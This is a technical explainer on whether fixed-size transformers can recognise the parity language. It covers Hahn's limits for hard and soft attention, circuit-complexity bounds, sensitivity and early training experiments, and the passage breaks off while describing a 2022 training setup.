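# Parity and transformers: what a fixed-size transformer can compute, and why training rarely finds it

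## Parity, transformers and what it means to recognise a language

The parity problem asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 10110, which contains three, the answer is yes. The problem can also be stated in terms of a *formal language*, which is any set of strings. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) defines PARITY as the language of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) uses the strings with an even number instead. This makes no substantive difference, because swapping a machine's yes and no answers turns a recogniser for one language into a recogniser for the other. Hahn also gives an everyday example, which is that working out whether "not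 not not true" is true requires finding out whether the number of nots is odd.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, in *Attention Is All You Need*, at first for machine translation. The GPT and BERT language models are transformers. Transformers trained on examples usually fail at parity, although it looks far easier than translation and researchers have built transformers by hand that solve it exactly.

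### A machine with two states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string once, from left to right, and each symbol determines which state comes next. PARITY needs two states, "even" and "odd". The automaton starts in "even", switches state whenever it reads a 1 and stays put when it reads a 0. On 10110 it runs as follows:

| Step | Symbol read | State before | State after |
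|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | even | odd |
| 2 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 3 | 1 | odd | even |
| 4 | 1 | even | odd |
| 5 | 0 | odd | odd |

It stops in "odd" and accepts. The same two states serve for a string of five symbols or five million.

A recurrent neural network works in much the same way. It reads one symbol per step and updates a vector, the hidden state, using only the previous state and the current symbol. For PARITY, the hidden state can be a single number h that starts at 0 and becomes |h − x| when the network reads the bit x. On 10110, h takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which is the automaton's path with 1 standing for "odd". Hahn points out that even simple recurrent networks can compute every regular language, meaning every language that some finite automaton recognises. Hahn and Rofin (2024) note in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that recurrent models also learn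 PARITY easily and stay correct on longer strings.

A recurrent network needs n steps, one after another, to process a string of length n. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to avoid this. It processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers (their own model had six on the input side), so a string of 10,000 symbols gets no more rounds of computation than a string of ten. A transformer therefore cannot copy the automaton step by step. It also cannot combine the bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, because that takes 14 rounds for 10,000 bits and the number grows with the length. But one position can gather information from every other position in a single round.

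### One layer of a transformer

The network first turns each symbol into a vector of d numbers. It adds a vector for the token (here 0 or 1) and a vector for the place in the string, the positional encoding:

uᵢ = TE(xᵢ) + PE(i)

Without the second term, a layer in which every position draws on the whole string could not tell 10110 from 01101.

Attention comes next. Three matrices of weights, Q, K and V, turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j:

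sᵢⱼ = (Quᵢ · Kuⱼ) / √d

The softmax function converts the scores at position i into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head (the name for one such unit) outputs the weighted average of the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

hᵢ = aᵢ₁Vu₁ + … + aᵢₙVuₙ

A layer usually has several heads with their own matrices, and it adds up their outputs. It then adds the original vector back in, a shortcut that engineers call a residual connection, and applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately:

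cᵢ = uᵢ + hᵢ

yᵢ = cᵢ + W₂ max(0, W₁cᵢ + b₁) + b₂

The vectors y₁, …, yₙ are the input of the next layer. The feed-forward network's only non-linearity is the function max(0, ·), called ReLU.

Each position thus receives information from other positions only as averages, and parity is hard to compute from an average. If all scores are equal and each token's value is its own bit, the head outputs k/n, where k is the number of 1s. For 10110 that is 0.6. For a string of 1,000 symbols, the feed-forward network has to output no at 0.500 and yes at 0.501. A ReLU network with a single number as input computes a piecewise linear function, and the network's size limits how many pieces that function can have. But the right answer changes n times between k = 0 and k = n, so this simplest plan must fail for long enough strings, whatever the weights.

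A head can also concentrate on a few positions by giving them higher scores, but if the scores stay fixed, those positions' share of the weight shrinks as the input gets longer. If one position scores 5 and all the others score 0, it receives 60 per cent of the weight among 100 positions and about 1.5 per cent among 10,000. Many theoretical papers therefore study hard attention, an idealised form in which the head copies the value at the position with the highest score. In practice, people train softmax attention, also called soft attention.

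The last component is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector v to mean 0 and variance close to 1:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / √(var(v) + ε)

(Two further sets of weights may then stretch and shift the result.) The constant ε matters a great deal for parity. Take the vector (s, −s), whose mean is 0 and whose variance is s². With ε = 0 the output is (1, −1) for every positive s, so the operation can amplify an arbitrarily small signal to full size. With ε > 0 it magnifies by at most 1/√ε. If ε is 0.00001, that limit is about 316, and s = 0.0001 comes out as roughly 0.03. The original definition of layer normalisation had no ε. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, know of no implementation that leaves it out, because the arithmetic becomes unstable without it. Some theoretical papers set ε to zero, some keep it positive, and others drop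 layer normalisation. The survey lists ten respects in which the transformers of different papers differ, and several apparent contradictions about parity result from one of them.

Another of the ten is which positions a head may attend to. Under full attention, the sum in the softmax runs over the whole string. Under causal attention it stops at position i, so each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. At the third symbol of 10110, for example, the average covers only 1, 0 and 1. Language models that generate text need causal attention because the later symbols do not exist yet when the model predicts the next one. In a single-layer network the choice makes no difference at the last position, where every symbol is available either way, as Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) remark in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*. With two or more layers it matters, because under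 causal attention the earlier positions pass on vectors that contain no information about the symbols after them, including how many there are.

### One set of weights for every length

To get a yes or no from all this, the network takes the final vector at one agreed position and reduces it to a single number T(x). The position may be the last one, the first one, or an extra token that the designer adds to the string; under causal attention it has to be the last. A transformer recognises PARITY if one choice of layers, heads, vector size and weights gives, for every length n and every string x of that length,

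T(x) > 0 when x has an odd number of 1s, and T(x) < 0 when it has an even number.

Some authors state the rule as "the probability of yes exceeds one half" or "the token 1 gets the highest score", which is equivalent.

To recognise a language, a network must classify strings of every length correctly with the same weights. If there were a maximum length, every language would be finite, as Strobl and colleagues observe, and a large enough table of answers would recognise it. If the designer could build a new network for each length n, parity would be easy. Chiang and Cholak go through a classic example, a feed-forward network that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. It has n hidden units. Unit j outputs 1 if the string contains at least j ones and 0 otherwise, and the output layer adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. On 10110 the five units give 1, 1, 1,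 0, 0, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means the number of ones is odd. A string of six symbols needs a network with a sixth unit, so the construction describes infinitely many networks, one for each length.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention layer with no feed-forward network can compute the parity of n bits with n heads but not with n − 1, however long its vectors or precise its numbers. One head is enough if the network behind it may grow more complex with n, which Hsu (2026) describes as an easy construction in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*. Here too, each new length needs a bigger network, so neither result gives a transformer that recognises PARITY in the sense above.

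Theorists call the strict requirement uniformity, and it comes in degrees. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) works with a "transformer family", which has a separate transformer for each length, provided one fixed algorithm can construct them all. Without some such condition, the results would be meaningless. Strobl and colleagues give the example of Boolean circuits. If nothing links the circuits in a family, the family can recognise languages that no computer program can decide, because the designer can build the answer for each length into the circuit for that length. Their survey treats a transformer whose weights change with n as a stronger departure from uniformity than one whose positional encoding does, and a transformer whose number of weights grows with n as stronger still.

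In an intermediate case, a transformer has the same weights at every length but still depends on the input length n through its positional encoding. Chiang and Cholak's transformer for parity has fixed weights, but one entry of its positional encoding is i/n, so at the fifth position that entry is 0.5 in a string of ten and 0.05 in a string of a hundred. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, object to resetting such an encoding for every longer input. The objection is stronger under causal attention, because position i would have to carry information about symbols that have not arrived. A positional encoding is length-independent if it depends on i alone. When a paper announces a transformer for parity "at all lengths", it is worth checking whether it keeps the encoding constant as well as the weights.

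### Being right and being sure

Recognition requires only that the output have the correct sign, so an output of 0.000001 counts as a yes just as much as an output of 10. The *margin* is the distance between the output and the decision threshold. Hsu's formal version has a threshold τ and a margin γ > 0, and requires the output to be at least τ + γ on every string in the language and at most τ − γ on every other string. For a transformer that has to work at all lengths, the relevant quantity is the smallest margin over all strings of length n, which can be positive for every n and still shrink towards zero as n grows. Multiplying the output by a constant does not prevent this, because the scaled margin still shrinks towards zero, and a multiplier that grew with n would break uniformity.

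Papers on training usually express the same thing as cross-entropy. A sigmoid function turns the output s = T(x) into a probability of "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

If a network assigns probability p to "yes", its cross-entropy on a string, in bits, is −log₂ p when the right answer is yes and −log₂(1 − p) when it is no. A network that always gives p = ½, the equivalent of tossing a coin, scores exactly 1 bit. On a string in PARITY, a logit of 5 gives a cross-entropy of about 0.01 bits, a logit of 1 gives 0.45, 0.1 gives 0.93, and 0.001 gives 0.9993. A network whose logits have the right sign on every string but a size of only 0.001 therefore has perfect accuracy, yet almost the same cross-entropy as the coin. Chiang and Cholak add a stricter standard than plain recognition, which requires the cross-entropy to stay below some fixed bound, itself less than 1 bit, on strings of every length.

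### How much a function depends on its bits

Parity is an extreme case as measured by sensitivity. The *sensitivity* of a yes-or-no function at a string x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer. The *average sensitivity* is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n. O'Donnell (2012), in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, also calls it total influence, and computes it by summing, over all positions, the fraction of strings on which flipping the bit at that position changes the answer.

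Flipping any bit of a string changes whether its number of 1s is odd or even, so PARITY has average sensitivity n, the largest value possible. The language FIRST contains the strings that begin with a 1. Only the first position affects membership, so its average sensitivity is 1 at every length.

Majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are 1s, lies in between. O'Donnell treats the bits as votes. With an odd number n of voters, a single voter decides the election only if the other n − 1 split evenly. For n = 5, the other four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are ties, so each voter is decisive with probability 6/16 and the average sensitivity is 5 × 6/16 = 1.875. For large n, the probability of a tie is about √(2/(πn)), so the average sensitivity is n times that, or about √(2n/π).

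| Function | Sensitivity at 10110 | Average, n = 5 | Average, n = 101 | Average, n = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 3 | 1.875 | about 8 | about 80 |
| PARITY | 5 | 5 | 101 | 10,001 |

Majority's sensitivity varies widely around its average. Most long strings are so lopsided that no single flip changes the outcome, but when a string is right at the threshold, roughly half of the possible flips do. With parity, every flip changes the outcome, whatever the string.

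A transformer's output is a real number, so Hahn and Rofin use a version of average sensitivity that covers real-valued functions. They write yes and no as 1 and −1, square the change in output that each flip causes, divide by 4 and add up the results over the positions. This matches the ordinary count for a function that outputs only 1 and −1, but it is much smaller for a network whose outputs stay close to 0. Suppose a network gets PARITY right on every string of length 1,000 but only ever outputs 0.01 or −0.01. Each flip changes the output by 0.02 and contributes 0.0001, so the output has an average sensitivity of 0.1, while the yes-or-no answer given by its sign has an average sensitivity of 1,000. A bound on the output's average sensitivity therefore limits how confident a network can be, but only a bound on the answer's average sensitivity can show that no solution exists.

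### Existence, confidence and training

Asking whether a transformer can do parity thus raises three separate questions. The first is whether a solution exists, meaning one set of weights that gives the right sign on every string of every length. The second is whether that solution is confident, meaning that its margin stays above some fixed positive number however long the strings become. The third is whether training finds it. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, by gradient descent, to lower the cross-entropy on example strings. These examples have a maximum length, so a network can fit all of them and still be wrong on longer strings. Researchers call success on the longer strings length generalisation, and for parity it has been the hardest part to achieve. In experiments by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers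 to Recognize Formal Languages*, 2020), transformers struggled with parity even on short strings.

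## The first limits on self-attention, 2019 to 2022

In a 2019 preprint, published in a journal in 2020, Hahn gave the first proofs that fixed-size transformers have trouble with parity. One proof shows that no fixed-size transformer with hard attention recognises PARITY, so any such network gives some wrong answers. The other, for soft attention, limits only the network's confidence, which falls towards 50% as the input grows, although every answer may still be right. The two results are easy to confuse because Hahn's abstract combines them in one claim, that self-attention "cannot model periodic finite-state languages", of which PARITY is the simplest, unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input.

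### Capturing the heads

In Hahn's version of hard attention, a head reads the position with the highest score, or the earliest such position if several tie. The proof makes almost no other assumptions. The scores may be any function of two vectors, the feed-forward part may be any function, and the vectors may be replaced by any kind of object, so the result still holds with larger weights or unlimited precision.

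A restriction sets some of the input bits to chosen values and leaves the others free. Hahn proved that for any hard-attention transformer and any fraction C below 1, there is a constant c, independent of the input length n, such that for every sufficiently large n, some restriction leaves at least Cn bits free and makes the transformer's output depend on at most c of them.

Suppose that C is 0.9 and c is 50, and take strings of a million symbols. An adversary who knows the weights can fix 100,000 bits so that only 50 of the remaining 900,000 can influence the transformer's answer. Flipping any of the other 899,950 changes the parity but not the answer, so the transformer is wrong either before or after the flip. Whatever values the 50 influential bits take, exactly half of the settings of the other free bits give an odd total, so the transformer misclassifies half of all the strings that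 share the fixed bits.

Fixing a few bits can stop nearly all the others from affecting which position a head reads. Consider a head whose score for position j is j if the bit there is 1, and 0 if the bit is 0. This head finds the last 1 in the string, and every bit can affect where that is. But if the adversary sets the last bit to 1, the head reads that position whatever the rest of the string contains. The same method works for any head. Suppose we rank the positions from highest to lowest by the best score each could reach with either value of its bit. If the adversary gives the tenth position its higher-scoring value, the head can only read one of the first ten.

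Each position has its own heads, so a string of length n has nH of them, for H heads per layer, and fixing a separate bit for each would use up the whole string. (A query also depends on the bit at its own position, so each head needs two lists, one for each value of that bit.) Hahn solves this in two steps. If one position is near the top of very many lists, fixing that single bit captures many heads at once, and this can happen only a limited number of times before no heads are left. Afterwards every position is near the top of only a bounded number of the remaining lists, and Hahn fixes each remaining bit with a small probability q, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. A head remains uncaptured only if none of the first k positions on its list is fixed to its higher-scoring value, which has probability (1 − q/2)ᵏ. With q = 0.1 and k = 200 this is about 1 in 28,500.

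In a string of a million positions, about 35 heads would still escape on average. Hahn therefore uses the Lovász local lemma. If each event in a collection is unlikely enough and depends on only a bounded number of the others, the lemma guarantees a positive probability that none of them happens. The lists now overlap so little that the lemma applies once k is large enough, and the required k does not depend on n. Some way of fixing the bits therefore captures every head in the layer.

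Each output vector of the first layer now depends on a bounded number of free bits: those its heads can still reach and, through the residual connection, the bit at its own position. Hahn removes this layer, treats its outputs as the inputs of a transformer with one layer fewer, and repeats the argument. Fixing a position to its best value now means fixing the few bits that its value depends on. If 90 per cent of the string must stay free in a two-layer transformer, each round may fix about 5 per cent. When no attention layer is left, the output depends on a bounded number of bits.

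Under that bound, a vector that depends on c bits before a round may depend on c(2ᶜkH + 1) after it. With one head and k = 200, the bound rises from 1 to 401 in the first round and past 2⁴⁰¹ in the second, so for two layers the proof applies only to strings too long to exist in practice. Hahn points out that the results are asymptotic and that for any maximum length one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length. Its layers, heads or weights must grow with that maximum.

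### Why the language 1* is safe

The need for memory does not explain why PARITY is hard for transformers. The language 1*, the strings that contain no 0, also has a two-state automaton, and a hard-attention transformer recognises it with one head. The head scores 0s above 1s, so it reads a 0 if there is one, and the network rejects if the head reads a 0. Hahn's theorem holds for this transformer too. Setting one bit to 0 fixes what the head reads, so the output no longer depends on the other bits. This is correct for 1*, because any string that contains a 0 is outside the language.

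Hahn's general criterion is that hard attention fails on a language if some constant fraction of the symbols can be fixed without determining whether the string belongs to the language. PARITY meets this criterion, because the parity of a million-bit string is still undetermined after 999,999 of the bits are fixed. Majority also meets it, because fixing a tenth of the bits does not determine which value is more common. The language of correctly nested brackets meets it too, because if the first fifth of the string is fixed as opening brackets and the last fifth as closing ones, there are still many ways to complete the string, both balanced and unbalanced.

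Strobl and colleagues report that in 2023 Angluin, Chiang and Yang found exactly which languages transformers can recognise with one version of hard attention, in which a head sees only strictly earlier positions and ties go to the latest. Without positional encodings, these transformers recognise exactly the *star-free* languages, those that can be described using union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for repetition. Despite its name, 1* is star-free, because it is the complement of the set of strings that contain a 0. PARITY is not star-free, so these transformers cannot recognise it.

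### From Boolean circuits to transformers

Hahn took the idea of restrictions from the theory of Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. In *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (1984), Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that if the depth of the circuits stays fixed while n grows, the number of gates needed to compute parity grows faster than any polynomial in n, even when AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Ajtai independently proved the same result.

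The proof leaves each bit free with probability 1/√n and fixes the others at random, so about 1,000 of a million bits stay free. An OR gate outputs 1 as soon as any input is 1. If it has 100 different inputs, the chance that none of them is fixed to 1 is around 10⁻³⁰, so the gate almost certainly becomes the constant 1. A gate with few inputs is left with hardly any free ones. A second round of random fixing has the same effect one level up. Each small subcircuit, an AND of several ORs, then depends on a bounded number of bits, so it can be rewritten as an OR of ANDs without adding many gates. The new ORs merge with the ORs on the next level, which removes one level from the circuit.

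Parity with some bits fixed is still the parity of the remaining bits or its negation. Fixing bits to collapse a layer would therefore turn a polynomial-size parity circuit of depth d into one of depth d − 1, and so on down to depth 2, where Lupanov had already proved that parity needs exponentially many gates. Hahn's proof also fixes bits, collapses a layer and repeats, but it needed a new way to find the restrictions. One input can determine an OR gate's output, whereas an attention head compares real-valued scores from all over the string. Hahn's restrictions also keep a constant fraction of the string free, while those of Furst and colleagues keep only about √n bits free.

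Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, connected the two fields more directly by turning the transformer into a circuit. They proved that every language recognised by a hard-attention transformer of Hahn's kind belongs to AC⁰, the class of languages recognised by families of AND/OR/NOT circuits, one for each input length n, with constant depth and size at most polynomial in n. PARITY does not belong to AC⁰, so Hahn's result follows, as do the same results for majority and bracket matching.

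The proof works because a hard-attention head collects little information. Hao and colleagues replace every vector with a complete record of what went into it. At the input, the record consists of the symbol, its position and the length of the string. For a string of a million symbols, this takes 2 + 20 + 20 = 42 bits. In each layer, a position keeps its own record and adds the record each head copies, so with two heads the record triples, to 126 bits after one layer and 378 after two. In general, the size of the record is proportional to log n.

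A depth-3 circuit can compute any function of so few bits by listing all the cases. A table with 2³⁷⁸ rows is enormous, but its size is about n¹⁹, which is polynomial in n. The scores can be real numbers, but only their order matters, so Hao and colleagues replace each score with its rank among the possible scores. The circuit then compares all pairs of positions, finds the leftmost position with the top rank and copies its record. Each transformer layer becomes eleven levels of gates, regardless of the string's length.

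This argument depends on how a head handles tied scores. If it averages over the tied positions instead of choosing one, its output can be the average of any subset of the records. There are exponentially many subsets, so the bit count no longer holds. Such a head can give every position the same score and return k/n, the fraction of 1s, which is enough to decide majority. Hao and colleagues conclude that averaging hard attention recognises languages outside AC⁰.

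The relevance of the hard-attention results to real transformers is therefore debatable. In their favour, Hahn cites studies of trained models in which the most important heads concentrate on one or a few positions. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) calls hard attention a strong assumption and points to trained transformers that solve counting tasks by spreading attention evenly, which hard attention does not allow. This objection is serious for parity because a transformer can get the count by averaging over the whole string, and the proof excludes that operation.

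### One symbol in n

Hahn's second result is a lemma that uses the fact that soft attention always averages. Changing a single input symbol, other than the last, changes the network's final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. In Hahn's set-up the last position holds an end marker, so the lemma covers all the bits.

The lemma needs three assumptions. The weights are the same for every n. The positional vectors stay below some fixed size, however long the string is. The feed-forward part is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that, for some constant Λ, changing its input by δ changes its output by at most Λδ. A ReLU network with fixed weights satisfies this condition.

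Under these assumptions, all vectors in the network have bounded size, because averages of bounded vectors are bounded. So there are constants A and G such that every score lies between −A and A and every value vector Vuⱼ has length at most G. Now change the symbol at position m and look at a head at some other position i in the first layer. Its output is a fraction:

hᵢ = N / Z

N = exp(sᵢ₁)Vu₁ + … + exp(sᵢₙ)Vuₙ

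Z = exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)

Only the m-th term of each sum changes. N therefore changes by at most 2G·exp(A) and Z by at most exp(A), while Z itself is at least n·exp(−A). Writing N′, Z′ and hᵢ′ for the quantities after the change, we have

hᵢ − hᵢ′ = (N − N′)/Z + hᵢ′ · (Z′ − Z)/Z

Since hᵢ′ is an average of value vectors, its length is at most G, and the whole difference is at most 3G·exp(2A)/n. (Hahn's printed proof leaves out the second term, the effect of the symbol on the attention weights. That term is also of order 1/n, so the lemma still holds.) With several heads the differences add up, and the feed-forward part multiplies the total by at most Λ. So after the first layer, the vector at position m may have changed by a constant amount, and every other vector has changed by an amount of order 1/n.

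The later layers preserve this pattern. In the sums N and Z, one term can change by a constant amount and the n − 1 others by order 1/n each, so the total change is at most a constant. Dividing by Z, which is proportional to n, gives order 1/n again. The constant grows with every layer, but the number of layers does not depend on n. Hahn contrasts this with a recurrent network for PARITY, where flipping one bit flips the final state at any input length.

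The size of the constant matters in practice. If G = 1 and all scores lie between −1 and 1, the output of one head in the first layer can change by at most about 22/n. If the scores range from −10 to 10, the bound is about 1.5 billion divided by n. Two averages of vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so this second bound is informative only for strings longer than about 700 million symbols. A network with large weights can therefore stay sensitive to single symbols at every length its users need.

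### What the lemma implies for parity

The network's decision value T(x) is a linear function of the final vector, so for two strings x and x′ that differ in one bit,

|T(x) − T(x′)| ≤ K/n

for some constant K. For PARITY exactly one of the two strings is in the language. If the network is right on both, one value is positive and the other negative, and each must lie within K/n of zero. Every string has such a neighbour. A soft-attention transformer that satisfies the assumptions and recognises PARITY therefore has a margin of at most K/n on every string, and not just on a few awkward ones. With K = 20, its cross-entropy is at least 0.86 bits at length 100 and at least 0.9986 bits at length 10,000.

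Averaged over all strings of length n, the network's cross-entropy cannot fall below 1 bit by more than an amount of order 1/n, even if the network does badly on some strings to do well on others. Each string can be paired with the one that differs only in its first bit. The network gives both nearly the same output although their correct answers are opposite, so any confidence that lowers the loss on one raises it at least as much on the other.

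Hahn states this consequence for a prediction task. A two-state automaton writes bits at random and may stop only after an even number of 1s. The network has to predict the next symbol, which is 0, 1 or the end marker. As the strings get longer, the network's cross-entropy approaches that of a predictor that knows how common each symbol is but ignores the string.

A network can satisfy the lemma and still make no mistakes, because recognition depends only on the sign of the output. For example, a single head can recognise FIRST by giving the first position a score of 5 and a value of x₁ − ½, and every other position a score and value of 0. The output is about ±0.3 at length 100 and ±0.007 at length 10,000, so the margin shrinks as the lemma requires, but the sign is always correct.

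Hahn's paper left open whether a transformer could classify every string correctly for PARITY. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that does, although its margin shrinks towards zero as strings get longer. They also observe that layer normalisation with ε = 0 is not Lipschitz-continuous, so Hahn's lemma does not cover networks that use it.

### Why circuit theory could not settle the question

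Hahn explains the gap between the two results by noting that proving a limit on soft attention as strong as the one for hard attention "would settle a major open problem in computational complexity". The problem involves two more circuit classes. TC⁰ is like AC⁰ but also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. All three classes limit the number of gates to a polynomial in n.

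| Class | Gates | Depth | PARITY | Evaluating Boolean formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR, NOT; any number of inputs | constant | impossible | impossible |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus majority | constant | possible | unknown |
| NC¹ | AND, OR, NOT; at most two inputs | of order log n | possible | possible |

The task in the last column is to decide whether a formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) is true. It is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Hahn states in a footnote that proving soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas without error would separate NC¹ from LTC⁰, a restricted form of TC⁰.

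If transformers can simulate every circuit in a class, then those circuits cannot compute anything that transformers cannot. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that soft-attention transformers whose numbers have length proportional to log n can simulate any TC⁰ circuit family that a simple enough algorithm can generate, provided the input contains polynomially many extra blank symbols. These symbols give the network more positions to compute at. A proof that these transformers cannot evaluate formulas would prove that those circuits cannot either.

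Hahn's footnote is about formulas, and no comparable obstacle applies to PARITY. No one could have proved that soft attention fails at PARITY, because two layers of soft attention are enough to compute it.

Researchers also found circuit limits for soft attention, but these are too weak to exclude parity. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that soft-attention transformers belong to TC⁰ if every number in them has on the order of log n bits, which is enough to write down a position in the string. As in the proof by Hao and colleagues, the vectors are so short that depth-3 circuits can handle each operation on one or two of them by listing all the cases. The circuit must also add n numbers, once for the denominator of the softmax and once for the weighted average. Constant-depth circuits can do this with majority gates, but not with only AND, OR and NOT gates.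 A transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L, where a is the constant depth of the adding circuit.

Limits proved for transformers with limited precision might not apply to a transformer on paper, which uses exact real numbers. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended the TC⁰ limit to transformers whose numbers have polynomially many bits in n. It also proved that, even without rounding, any language a soft-attention transformer recognises with a margin of at least 2^(−p(n)), for some polynomial p, is in TC⁰. A margin that shrinks like 1/n or 1/n² is far above that threshold. Unless TC⁰ = NC¹, these transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas of every length.

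PARITY, however, is in TC⁰. Furst and colleagues sketched a circuit for it in 1984 to prove that majority, like PARITY, is not in AC⁰. A majority gate with some constant inputs added can test whether a string contains at least j ones. For five bits and j = 2, adding two constant 1s gives seven inputs, and at least four of them are 1 exactly when at least two of the original bits are 1. For a string of n bits, the circuit has such a gate for every j from 1 to n. The number of 1s is odd if, for some odd j, there are at least j ones but not at least j + 1. On 10110, this condition holds for j = 3. The circuit has constant depth and a number of gates proportional to n.

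Membership in TC⁰ therefore could not show that a soft-attention transformer of any depth fails at parity. In 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot compute parity, using average sensitivity instead of circuit classes.

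## Training transformers on parity, 2020 to 2023

Neither Hahn's theorems nor the circuit bounds predict what happens when researchers train a transformer on parity. They began trying this in 2020, before anyone knew whether a soft-attention solution existed. A trained network can fail to fit the training lengths, doing no better than chance even on strings like those it has seen, or it can fit them and fail on longer strings. Published scores do not always distinguish these failures, because some researchers test only at the training lengths and others only beyond them.

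### Predicting the next symbol, 2020

In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal trained small transformers on 27 formal languages and compared them with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common type of recurrent network. For PARITY, they trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on two sets of 2,000 strings, one with the same range of lengths and the other with lengths from 51 to 100.

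Bhattamishra and colleagues limited the transformers to four layers, four heads and vectors of 32 numbers so that they could not memorise the training set. The researchers tried roughly 160 combinations of settings for the transformer and 40 for the LSTM, and reported the average of the five best, so a typical run did worse than the reported figures.

Using causal attention, the networks had to name all the symbols that could legally come next at every position, rather than classify each string once. PARITY here is the set of strings with an even number of 1s, so another 0 or 1 is always legal, but the string may end only if the number of 1s so far is even. The task therefore amounts to reporting the running parity at each position. On 10010, the count of 1s runs 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, so the network should allow an ending only after the fourth and fifth symbols.

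Bhattamishra and colleagues counted a string as correct only if the network's output was right at every position. They chose this strict measure because a network that gives a single label per string can score well by picking up accidental regularities in the examples. Random guessing would get a string of 25 symbols right about once in 33 million attempts, whereas it scores 50 per cent on an ordinary yes-or-no test.

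| Network | Strings correct, up to 50 symbols | Strings correct, 51 to 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer | 68.7% | 0% |
| Transformer without residual connections | 23.0% | 0% |
| Transformer without positional encodings | 22.0% | 0% |

Under this metric, 68.7 per cent is far above chance. If errors were equally likely at every position, a network would need to be right about 98.5 per cent of the time at each step to get that share of 25-symbol strings right. If the test lengths were evenly spread, it could also reach that score by getting every string of up to about 35 symbols right and every longer one wrong. Either way, the transformer had learned something about parity at the training lengths but, unlike the LSTM, had not fitted them.

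The 0 per cent is harder to interpret. A string of 80 symbols counts as correct only if all 80 outputs are correct, so a network that is right up to position 50 and then guesses scores zero, as does one that guesses throughout. The transformer did not extend its solution, but we can't tell from this score how badly it failed.

The transformer in the third row of the table has no residual connections, as a check on how the full model got its score. Those connections carry the positional encodings past the attention heads, so the full model might solve part of the task by memorising what to do at each position. Without them, the network has to rely on what attention collects, and the score fell by two thirds. Some of the drop may be because networks are harder to train without residual connections.

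### Why causal attention needs to know the position

Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a network with causal attention needs positional encodings to compute running parity, even though parity does not depend on the order of the bits. In the string 11, the first position attends only to itself and the second attends to both, but the two input vectors are identical, and any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector. Both positions therefore produce the same output, although the running parity is odd at the first and even at the second. Further layers do not help, because they also receive identical vectors.

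By this argument the network makes a mistake on every string that begins with 11, which is a quarter of all strings of any given length. The 22 per cent in the table is compatible with that, since the network can still be right on other strings, particularly short ones. The proof assumes that the input contains only the bits. If every string began with a start marker, the marker's share of an evenly weighted average would shrink as the string grew, and the network could use this to work out how many symbols came before each position.

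The language (aa)\*, which consists of the strings of a's with even length, isolates this part of the problem. It is PARITY restricted to strings without 0s. Here the answer depends on the position alone, and the outcome depended entirely on the encoding. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on lengths up to 500 and tested up to 600, using transformers without residual connections:

| Positional encoding | Up to 500 symbols | 502 to 600 symbols |
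|---|---|---|
| Standard absolute | 1.3% | 0% |
| Relative | 0.6% | 0% |
| A trainable vector for each position | 100% | 0% |
| cos(iπ), which alternates between −1 and 1 | 100% | 100% |

With trainable vectors, the network fitted the training lengths perfectly, and the vectors, when plotted, showed a pattern close to cos(iπ). But training had never adjusted the vectors for positions above 500, so the network failed there. The encoding that alternates by design worked on both the training lengths and longer inputs.

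### Training with the right encoding, 2022

For full PARITY the alternating encoding is not enough, because the network also has to count the 1s. The two-layer transformer that Chiang and Cholak built by hand in 2022 uses an encoding with two entries, cos(iπ) and i/n. They also ran a more favourable experiment, in which they gave an untrained network the same two layers, two heads and fixed positional encodings, so that training only had to find the weights.

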